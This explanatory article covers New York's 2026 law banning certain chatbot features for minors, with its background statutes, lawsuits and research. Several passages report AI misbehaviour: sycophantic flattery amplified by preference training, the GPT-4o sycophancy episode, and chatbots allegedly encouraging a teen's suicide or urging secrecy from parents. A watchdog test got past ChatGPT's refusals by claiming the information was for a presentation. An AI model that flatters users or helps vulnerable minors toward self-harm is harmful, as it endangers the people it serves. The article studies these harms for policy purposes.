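# New York's 2026 law restricting AI chatbot features for minors

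## Companion chatbots and New York's rules before 2026

Article 48 of New York's General Business Law restricts how AI chatbots may behave toward people under 18. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026. It lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features", including flattery, claims to have human feelings and the reuse of personal details from earlier conversations. Companies may not provide any of these to users they know are minors or users whose age they have not checked. Under the bill that became the statute, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the restrictions take effect on January 1, 2027, and the state attorney general enforces them.

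The law grew out of concern about companion chatbots, which are conversational AI products built or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. It also covers general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which many people also confide in. Much of its legal framework comes from two older New York statutes, one on social media feeds and one on AI companions.

### How a chatbot comes to seem like a person

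Every such product runs on a language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Much of that text is speech by real people or fictional characters. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model trained this way learns to simulate many different characters, and that later training draws out one of them, the "Assistant", and refines it. On their account, someone chatting with an AI product is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. A shorter version from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also titled *The persona selection model*, includes an example in which Claude told employees that it would bring them snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie". Anthropic also trains Claude to respond warmly, so some of Claude's humanlike manner is the company's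 choice.

A company can make a chatbot play a character, such as a girlfriend or a wizard, instead of an assistant. The simplest way is to write a system prompt, a block of instructions placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user, that gives the character a name, a temperament and perhaps a life story. The more thorough way is to train the character into the model. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) call this training a critical part of how the industry finishes its models, and report that their method shapes a persona more effectively than a system prompt does.

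Neither method guarantees that the character will stay the same. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) includes a conversation between Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and a simulated user in emotional distress. Measurements of the model's internal activity show its persona moving away from the Assistant as the conversation continues. This single example doesn't show how often such drift happens, but legislators are worried about chatbots talking with distressed users.

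A language model does not by itself remember past conversations. The product around it stores a profile of the user, or pieces of old conversations, and inserts them into the text the model reads before it replies. This makes the user feel known, and it also seems to make the model more agreeable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each of which invited the model to endorse something the user had claimed. The researchers measured how often the models went along with claims that called for correction. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised that rate by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation full of personal material also raised it, even when it came from a different person, while a long stretch of dry analytical text lowered it slightly. The personas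 were synthetic and each model gave only one reply per message, so the study cannot show how months of remembered personal conversations affect the way a chatbot responds to a real teenager.

The last ingredient is approval. After the initial training, developers commonly show people pairs of replies, record which one they prefer, and train a second program, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then adjust the chatbot toward replies that score well. If people tend to prefer being agreed with, the chatbot drifts toward sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own good. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. In the idealised case, training changes the probability of a reply *y* to a prompt *x* like this:

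new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β · reward(*x*, *y*))

Here β measures how strongly the training favors replies with higher rewards. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies tend to carry more of that exponential weight than correcting ones. The training can only amplify a tendency to agree that the model already has. Suppose agreeing replies earn a reward of 1, correcting replies earn 0, and β is 1. A model that agreed with a false belief 50% of the time before training would agree about 73% of the time afterward, while one that agreed 1% of the time would rise to a little under 3%.

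The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* says the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on sycophancy* is the company's own tentative account of its accident, but it comes from people who could see the training.

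Two 2026 papers make it less certain how much training on people's approval is to blame for sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at each stage of their training. After training on example conversations but before any training on preferences, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after the preference stage. That stage raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) distinguished two kinds of sycophancy. Models that have had only their initial training already lean toward a claim stated in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer because the user objects is largely absent at that point but appears in every model that has had further training.

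The preference data is also mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people favoured the more agreeable reply only modestly overall, and often where agreement was warranted. But on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models, voters favoured the more validating reply by 23 points when the user had made an unsound moral or interpersonal claim. Quarrels with parents and partners, a daily subject for companion chatbots, fall in that category. In a dataset built to capture diverse values, people slightly favoured the less validating reply to such claims.

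These results are more compatible than their titles suggest. Shapira and colleagues describe a training stage that amplifies a model's existing tendency to flatter, and Yang and colleagues find that this tendency is already strong before that stage. The open models in both stage-by-stage studies are small, and no one has published the same measurements for a commercial companion product. Even so, if a company only stopped training its model on thumbs-up clicks, the model would probably still flatter users.

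### The SAFE for Kids Act

Before it turned to chatbots, New York had legislated against one other product design, the personalized social media feed. The Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, which Hochul signed in 2024, is now Article 45 of the General Business Law. It covers feeds on platforms like Instagram and TikTok that select and rank posts using what the company knows about the user. A platform may not show such a feed to someone under 18 without a parent's consent. Without consent, the minor sees posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order, or posts that are generally popular. The act also bars notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. without parental consent and sets penalties of up to $5,000 per violation.

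The sponsors explained this choice of target in their announcement, the New York State Senate's *Governor Hochul Signs Gounardes and Rozic's Landmark Child Internet Safety Legislation*. They argued that laws against harmful content get tied up in court and miss the root of the problem, which is the algorithm that keeps children scrolling. Article 48 similarly calls the twelve things it forbids "design features", though most of them concern the content of a chatbot's replies.

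Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1501* requires a platform to use "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods" to determine that a user is not a minor. The legislature left the attorney general to decide which methods qualify, taking into account their cost, their effectiveness and the size of the platform. The rules must offer several methods, at least one of which either does not rely solely on government identification or lets the user stay anonymous to the platform. The company must delete the information it collects for the check immediately afterwards, unless another law requires it to keep it.

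The act was to take effect 180 days after those rules were finalized. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules* reports that Attorney General Letitia James's office released the final version on July 28, 2026, and gives the act's starting date as January 25, 2027. For two years, then, New York had an age-checking law that was not yet in effect.

It also would not have reached chatbots. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1500* defines an addictive feed in terms of posts "generated or shared by users" of a service, and it exempts direct and private communications. A reply that a chatbot composes for one person is hard to fit into that definition.

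### Article 47, the first companion law

In January 2025, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez announced a bill that would have required parental consent before a minor could use a companion chatbot, Pluribus News reported. The state enacted a milder law that year as part of a budget bill, and it became Article 47. The legislation database AGORA reproduces the text in its entry *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")*. The law took effect on November 5, 2025 and made New York the first state to regulate emotionally responsive chatbots, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's overview *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025).

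Article 47 defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user. Romance, friendship and plain company all count. The system must do this in three ways, which the New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) lists as follows:

- it retains information from earlier interactions, and the user's preferences, to personalise the exchange and keep the user engaged;
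- it asks unprompted questions about emotions that go beyond a direct response to what the user wrote;
- it sustains an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

The definition joins its three items with "and", so a product has to do all three to be covered. A chatbot that remembers everything and will discuss a break-up for hours, but never brings up the user's feelings unprompted, arguably falls outside it. The definition, which covers far fewer products than Article 48, also excludes customer service bots, systems that businesses use internally, and any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. The maker of a general-purpose assistant could make a decent argument that the last exclusion applies, whatever its users talk about.

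Companies covered by Article 47, called operators, have two duties. The term also includes their affiliates and owners. The New York State Senate's *Section 1701* (2025) requires a protocol that makes "reasonable efforts" to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and that refers the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human. It must appear at the beginning of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues. Morrison Foerster describes the notice as also stating that the program cannot feel human emotions, but the enacted text does not require this.

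Only the attorney general can enforce these rules. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1703* (2025), she can ask a court to stop a violation and seek up to $15,000 for each day it lasts, with the money going to a state suicide prevention fund. When the law took effect, Governor Hochul warned AI companies in an open letter about young people turning to AI for friendship without adequate safeguards. Attorney General James promised to hold companies to account, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

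### What disclosure and crisis referral left alone

Under Article 47, a fifteen-year-old who spends two hours every evening with a companion chatbot that plays her boyfriend sees a notice when she starts. The character can then tell her it loves her, bring up last week's fight with her mother, take her side, and ask whether she is lonely. Her session ends before a second notice is due. One notice would also satisfy the law if she opened the app ten times in a day for twenty minutes each. The crisis protocol applies only if she writes something that the company's system recognises as suicidal or as a sign of self-harm, which may not happen until months into the relationship.

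Article 47 requires operators to tell users that they are not talking to a human and to have a protocol for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Neither duty requires a company to remove anything from its product. It may keep the persona, the memory and the training that rewards agreeable replies, and Article 47 has no separate rules for minors. The article's definition of an AI companion includes retaining a user's personal details and asking unprompted questions about feelings, but it uses these traits only to identify which products it covers, and operators may continue both practices. Article 48 prohibits versions of both in chatbots for minors.

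The lighter approach had practical advantages. A company could comply without learning anyone's age, since every user got the same notice, and a regulator could quickly check whether the notice was missing. Whether a reply is flattery is much harder to judge. But supporters of a new bill thought the harm lay in the relationship itself. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), a fact sheet from a children's advocacy group that worked on the bill, describes chatbots that simulate intimacy through "emotional mirroring, persistent validation, and constant availability", and contends that general-purpose assistants can do the same kinds of damage. A notice every three hours does not change how the chatbots behave. Gonzalez introduced the bill in January 2026, and the New York State Senate's announcement, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to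 Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, describes it as targeting features that create an emotional connection with minors. Article 47 remains in force alongside the new law.

### How a bill becomes law in New York

Article 47 had passed as part of the state budget, while Gonzalez's bill went through the ordinary legislative process. The glossary in the New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process* explains that a bill's number gains the next letter each time its sponsor amends it, and that both houses must pass identical text before the bill can go to the governor. S9051-B is therefore the second amended version, or "print". The governor has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill (thirty once the legislature has formally adjourned for the year), but that period starts only when the legislature delivers the bill, which can be months after the vote. A governor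 who dislikes part of a bill can also negotiate "chapter amendments". *How a Bill Becomes a Law* (2025), a guide from the insurance agents' association Big I New York, describes these as changes that the two sides agree to make once the bill is signed, so the print that passed both houses may not be the final wording of the law.

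## The deaths and lawsuits cited for the law, 2024 to 2026

When Governor Hochul signed the bill on October 28, 2026, she said in a news release that there had been "too many tragic incidents" (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). At the signing, she shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son died by suicide after prolonged use of a chatbot (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Hochul said the boy had told his parents nothing of his intentions but had discussed them with the chatbot, which was "actively encouraging him to end his own life."

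LaCasse does not name the mother, but she was almost certainly Maria Raine, who had gone to Albany to argue for the bill. Her son Adam was 16 and lived in California when he died in April 2025. In a statement about the new law, quoted in BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*, she and her husband Matthew said Adam "would still be here with us today" if not for a harmful relationship with a chatbot. Hochul's account of the letter follows the family's side of a lawsuit that OpenAI is contesting.

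### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

The first death to draw wide attention came a year earlier, in February 2024, when Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide. He had been using Character.AI, a service where people, many of them young, talk with well-known characters as friends or lovers. Black Belt News Network reports that he had fallen in love with a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the company behind the service, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She described the relationship as emotionally and sexually abusive, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. She also alleged that when her son struggled with suicidal thoughts, the chatbot urged him to "come home".

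Garcia argued in part that a 14-year-old in crisis could take "come home", an ordinary line in a love story, as an invitation to die. A filter that screens for talk of suicide would probably miss the phrase, and a rule against encouraging suicide might not cover it. This makes the persona important to her complaint, in which she objected to a product that let a child carry on a romance with a character presented as a person.

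Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the suit. In May 2025 the judge let most of it go ahead, declining at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so the judge made no finding about what happened to Sewell. The company stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18 in November 2025.

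Two months later Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits over minors' use of the chatbots, some involving deaths, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026). Garcia's suit was among them and ended without a trial, so no court decided whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant that OpenAI did not sell as a companion. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT coached their son in planning and taking his own life. Gioino (2026) reports in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* that the family also alleges the chatbot brought up suicide far more often than Adam did and made his suicidal thoughts seem normal.

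The complaint attributes this to design features of GPT-4o, the model Adam was using: a memory that stored intimate details about him, humanlike displays of empathy, sycophancy, and a tendency to keep conversations going. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that it admitted was sycophantic, but that update came out about two weeks after Adam died, so any sycophancy that played a part in his death came from an earlier version.

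In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and attributed the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said the family had quoted the chats selectively and out of context, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. Gioino still described the family's claims as allegations when Hochul signed the law eleven months later.

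The chat logs record what Adam wrote and what ChatGPT replied, and the two sides mostly disagree about what the whole record means. Logs can show that a chatbot discussed suicide with a minor, discouraged him from confiding in someone, or gave him a crisis number, but not whether he would have lived if the replies had been different. Lawyers would have to argue that using evidence from the rest of his life, including his health, family and friendships, much of which never appeared in the chats.

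OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals may help the law's supporters more than it helps the company. Article 47 relies on the same kind of referral. If ChatGPT made that many referrals and Adam kept returning to the conversation, referral was a weak safeguard for him. Neither death directly tests Article 47, because both boys lived in other states and died before it took effect.

### How the cases reached Albany

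When Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill in January 2026, her announcement referred to "tragic outcomes" and Attorney General James spoke of "overwhelming evidence" that chatbots were exposing children to dangerous content, but neither named a case. In February, when the bill cleared its first committee, the New York State Senate cited the Character.AI settlements as evidence that chatbots were being used in "seemingly dangerous, and in some instances fatal, ways". The word "seemingly" is appropriate because companies often settle without admitting fault.

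State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced Maria Raine on the Senate floor on May 12, told the chamber the story of Raine's son Adam, and presented her with a proclamation, according to the New York State Senate's release *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymembers Steve Otis and Michaelle Solages* (2026). Raine also met legislators about the bill. In the release, Gonzalez said that Adam "died by suicide with the help of ChatGPT".

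When the bill passed on June 5, its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, named Adam and said that lawmakers had to regulate chatbot developers to prevent deaths like his. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reported his remarks and noted that the link to ChatGPT was the family's allegation. Common Sense Media (2026), which supported the bill, stated the link as fact that day when it thanked Maria Raine for speaking out after a chatbot had "coached" her son to suicide. Gonzalez's statement on the bill's passage again referred to teen suicides linked to conversations with AI, as City & State (2026) reported.

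Common Sense Media had gathered more cases in its fact sheet for legislators. It directs readers to the stories of "Sewell, Adam, Juliana, and Sam", and separately lists seven lawsuits against OpenAI under the label "AI Delusional Disorder". Only one, *Lacey*, concerns a minor, a 17-year-old. The other six are about adults, whom Article 48 does not protect, so they are weak evidence for a rule limited to minors. They may still be relevant, since a chatbot that feeds an adult's delusions could presumably do the same to a teenager.

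### The states go to court

Meanwhile, state governments began suing chatbot companies under existing laws. Kentucky brought the first such case in 2026, against Character Technologies. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) says Kentucky objects to the service's humanlike design in its complaint. Florida filed the first state lawsuit against OpenAI on June 1, and also sued Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

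OpenAI responded that minors need significant protection and that it had built in that protection. Its statement, quoted in Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026), describes a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors, a tool that predicts a user's age, and parental monitoring. Users get the protective version by default if the company isn't confident about their age. "We know pointing to this work will not bring a child back", the company said.

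On October 14, 2026, two weeks before Hochul signed the law, eight more states sued OpenAI. Seven of them have Republican attorneys general: Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana and West Virginia. The eighth was Arizona. The attorneys general filed eight separate suits in their own state courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer, although news reports often treat them as a single case. The group is small compared with the 42 attorneys general who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, but that litigation had shown what such suits could achieve. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

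The eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They say the chatbot then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT pushes teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities, according to Gioino. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of "hurting kids" with a product that coaches people to suicide while acting as their "fake friend".

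The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). In reply, OpenAI conceded that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*. These include ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features introduced in August with stricter guardrails and parental controls. OpenAI also said it wanted rules for the whole industry and "not just one company".

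The states' suits rest on consumer protection law, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). A state can generally win such a suit by showing that a company misled the public about its product's safety or treated consumers unfairly, whereas a parent suing over a death must connect the product to that death. All eight states could therefore win without their courts deciding whether ChatGPT caused anyone's suicide.

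New York did not join them, but it had been investigating OpenAI. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that New York and California led a coalition of attorneys general looking into the company's handling of minors, its data practices and its methods of keeping users engaged. OpenAI said it was cooperating. The eight suits were filed four months after the New York legislature passed its bill, so they can't have influenced the text, though Hochul had them in mind when she signed.

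### The features the plaintiffs blame

The lawsuits and the statute overlap a good deal. The table compares the main complaints with the lettered list of banned features in the bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Lawsuit | What the plaintiffs blame | Closest items in Article 48 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | A fictional character acting as a child's lover; sexual content | (a) seeming human or alive; (b) implying a personal relationship; (l) sexually explicit content |
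| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Help with suicide; stored personal details; humanlike empathy; sycophancy; prolonged engagement | (i) promoting or facilitating suicide; (f) reusing personal information; (a); (d) flattery or sycophancy; (k) putting engagement above safety |
| Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies | Humanlike design | (a) |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | Concealing risks while marketing to children | None |
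| The eight states' suits against OpenAI | Agreeable, engaging design; discouraging teenagers from telling others | (d); (k); (j) encouraging secrecy or isolation |

The law does not cover some of the allegations. Arizona says ChatGPT asks teenagers for personal information, but Article 48 forbids such questions only when they are unprompted and about the teenager's emotions. It also has no general rule against bad medical advice. Florida's complaint is largely about what OpenAI told the public, while Article 48 regulates what a chatbot does with minors.

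The overlap also doesn't show that each banned feature was harmful in these cases. Adam's parents blame memory, sycophancy and direct help with suicide together. If they are right that these features led to his death, the direct help might have mattered most, with the others making him more inclined to listen. Or the months of attachment may have done more harm than any single reply. No trial has tested either explanation, but the difference matters for the statute, because item (i) alone would address the first, while most of the other items make sense only if the attachment is dangerous too.

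### Why cases can't give a rate

Before a lawsuit is filed, a family has to find the chatbot conversations, suspect that they mattered, and persuade a lawyer to take the case. Advocates then choose the most striking cases to bring to legislators. Platformer counts dozens of private suits against OpenAI, but that number depends on how many people sue as well as how many come to harm. It leaves out harm that goes undiscovered because nobody opens the dead child's account, and it may include suits that blame a chatbot for a death it had no part in.

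The deaths cited for the law are missing a comparison with chatbot use among teenagers in general. Yanes cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once. Suppose that 50 teenagers die by suicide in a year and that chatbots have no effect on the risk. About 36 of them would still have used one. Many teenagers who die by suicide will therefore have used a chatbot even if chatbots are harmless, and only a rate clearly above 72% would suggest that they are not.

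Even a higher rate would be hard to interpret, because lonely or depressed teenagers may turn to chatbots more than others do. Researchers would have to compare users and non-users who were in similar distress to begin with. They would also have to count the teenagers whom a chatbot persuaded to call a crisis line or talk to a parent. Court cases leave these teenagers out because such conversations don't lead to lawsuits.

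The logs are better evidence than the mere fact that someone used a chatbot, since they can record the chatbot doing something no one would defend. One authentic transcript of a chatbot encouraging a child to die proves that the failure is possible, and probably justifies forbidding it, since the ban hardly affects other users. But bans on flattery, personal opinions and remembered details change every minor's conversations, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong, so whether they are justified depends on how often those features do harm.

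## What studies had found about teenagers and chatbots by 2026

By the time Hochul signed the law, researchers had surveyed many thousands of young people about chatbots but had run few experiments with young participants. A survey can show how many teenagers confide in a chatbot and whether those who do are lonelier than those who don't. To learn whether flattery or a human persona does harm, researchers have to vary that feature and compare the results, and most who had tried this recruited adults.

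### How many teenagers confide in a chatbot

A Common Sense Media survey produced the best-known figure, that 72% of teenagers have tried an AI companion (*Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*, 2025). It also found that 52% used one at least a few times a month. The group surveyed a representative sample of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025, according to *One-Third of Teens Are as ‘Satisfied’ Talking to a Chatbot* (Klein, 2025).

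Those percentages depend on a broad definition of companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want". Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) points out that this included tools like ChatGPT as well as apps like Replika. Axios also wrote that 72% of teenagers use AI "for companionship", but Klein reports that only about a third of the teenagers who had used a companion, or roughly a quarter of all teenagers, did so for social interaction. Michael Robb, the head of research at Common Sense Media, told her the total was so high that he wondered whether some teenagers had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, though he still thought a lot of them were using companions.

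Pew Research Center got much lower numbers when it asked teenagers what they used chatbots for. It surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages in the autumn of 2025, and 64% of them used chatbots, mostly to find information or do schoolwork, Courthouse News reports. In Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support. The figures for adults were similar in Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), with 10% using chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

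In November 2025, the research organization RAND surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. Its *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, about the same share as had received counseling from a mental health professional. RAND compares this with 13.1% "a year earlier", but Psychiatric News' *More Than One in Eight U.S. Youth Use AI Chatbots* dates the earlier survey to February and March 2025, so the increase took eight or nine months. The 19.2% figure somewhat overstates use among the minors Article 48 protects, because it includes people aged 18 to 21, who sought this kind of help more often than younger teenagers did.

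*AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17, found a higher number. Of the 86% who used any kind of AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, or about 32% of all the children. Differences in how the questions were worded probably explain much of the gap with Pew. A girl who asks ChatGPT how to answer an angry friend has discussed a personal problem, but she may not think of it as emotional support. When asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56% of children chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Among the least happy children, 16% chose a chatbot.

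Common Sense Media released the newest national survey, of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, on October 27, 2026, the day before the signing. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reported that 36% of nine-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds had used one, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Only 11% of the teenagers who used AI said they enjoyed it "a lot", and 4% of the young people named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without. Most of them don't seem very attached to chatbots, but these percentages would barely change if a small group were heavily attached, and the law's supporters worry most about that group.

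### Adults posing as teenagers

Surveys depend on what teenagers notice and are willing to admit. Several groups have instead had adults pose as teenagers and record the replies.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT for its report *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers opened accounts for fictional 13-year-olds and wrote 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They repeated the prompts until they had 1,200 replies, and judged 53% of the replies harmful. When ChatGPT refused, they could often get an answer by saying the information was for a presentation or a friend.

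For his 2025 paper *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark presented ten therapy and companion chatbots with three fictional teenagers. Each teenager asked the chatbot to endorse two bad ideas, such as dropping out of school or avoiding all human contact for a month. The chatbots endorsed the idea in 19 of 60 cases, or 32%. Four of the ten endorsed at least half of the ideas, and none opposed all six. The test was small, but it is relevant to the law's bans on flattery and on encouraging isolation, as well as to dangerous advice.

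Two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adults spend 50 hours on Character.AI using accounts registered to children. *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) reports 669 harmful interactions, an average of one every four and a half minutes, with sexual exploitation the most common kind. Futurism reports that Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab also assessed companion apps and concluded that none was safe for anyone under 18. Common Sense Media's fact sheet for New York's legislators cites the group's own testing as proof that chatbots "easily produce" sexual content and dangerous advice, but does not report how often they did so.

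These tests show that the products could produce such replies for an account that looked like a child's. They don't show how often real children received them, because the testers chose what to ask. If, for example, one conversation in a thousand contained a request like those in *Fake Friend*, and ChatGPT answered 53% of them harmfully, a harmful reply would turn up in about one conversation in 1,900. That could still be many conversations, given how many teenagers use ChatGPT.

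In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 17% of children who had used chatbots said that one had shown or told them something that wasn't okay or wasn't meant for their age. Only a third of these children told a trusted adult about the most recent incident. The question covered everything from a swear word to encouragement of self-harm, so the 17% is not a rate of serious harm.

The tests also go out of date quickly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT before OpenAI introduced its parental controls, and the advocacy groups tested Character.AI before the company ended open-ended chat for minors. Knowing what Article 48 would change in 2027 requires new tests of the products minors can still use.

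### Whether chatbots make teenagers lonelier

Teenagers who turn to chatbots in distress have worse mental health, on average, than those who don't. The Jed Foundation, a suicide prevention charity, surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students between October 2025 and April 2026. More than half used AI when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, according to The Jed Foundation's *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026). NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that these students were more likely to have poor mental health and a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. The sample was not random. The students came from 21 schools and school districts already enrolled with the charity, according to The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*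 (2026).

Common Sense Media found a similar pattern in March 2026. Of the children who used AI daily, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who used it less than once a month or never. Daily users rated their happiness at 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.5 for those who never used AI. This is weak evidence about companionship in particular, because the survey counted search summaries and image generators as AI. Gallup asked directly about companionship in a study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, many of them adults, in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026).

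These findings don't establish that chatbots cause loneliness. Kayla Anderson, the psychologist who led the Jed Foundation's research, told NPR that her data can't show whether AI use worsens students' mental health or whether distressed students are more likely to turn to AI. Common Sense Media and Gallup give a similar warning about their results.

Following the same teenagers over time lets researchers see which problem comes first. *AI Technology Panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,843 adolescents with an average age of 13. Those with more anxiety and depression in the first round were more likely to be dependent on AI in the second, but dependence in the first round didn't predict worse mental health later. That supports the idea that troubled teenagers go looking for chatbots. But participants answered questions about AI in general, and they did so before today's companion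 products were common. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data from other researchers suggest both that teenagers with worse mental health seek out AI and that it "may be exacerbating" their difficulties.

The largest trial on this question involved only adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so this correlation doesn't show that heavier use caused the harm. People randomly assigned to talk about personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything,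 but they also tended to become less dependent on the chatbot.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Other experiments with adults have found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People who used the chatbot every day for a week felt less lonely after each session. The researchers attribute much of the effect to feeling heard. A chatbot could make users feel heard by responding closely to what they write or by claiming to care. Article 48 prohibits only the second, so what teenagers would lose under the law may depend partly on which of these produces the effect.

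*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) studied 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Participants got either four weeks of access to a chatbot or a place on a waiting list. Symptoms fell more in the group with access. But experts had developed the chatbot for treatment and staff monitored the conversations, so the result may not apply to teenagers who confide in a general-purpose assistant.

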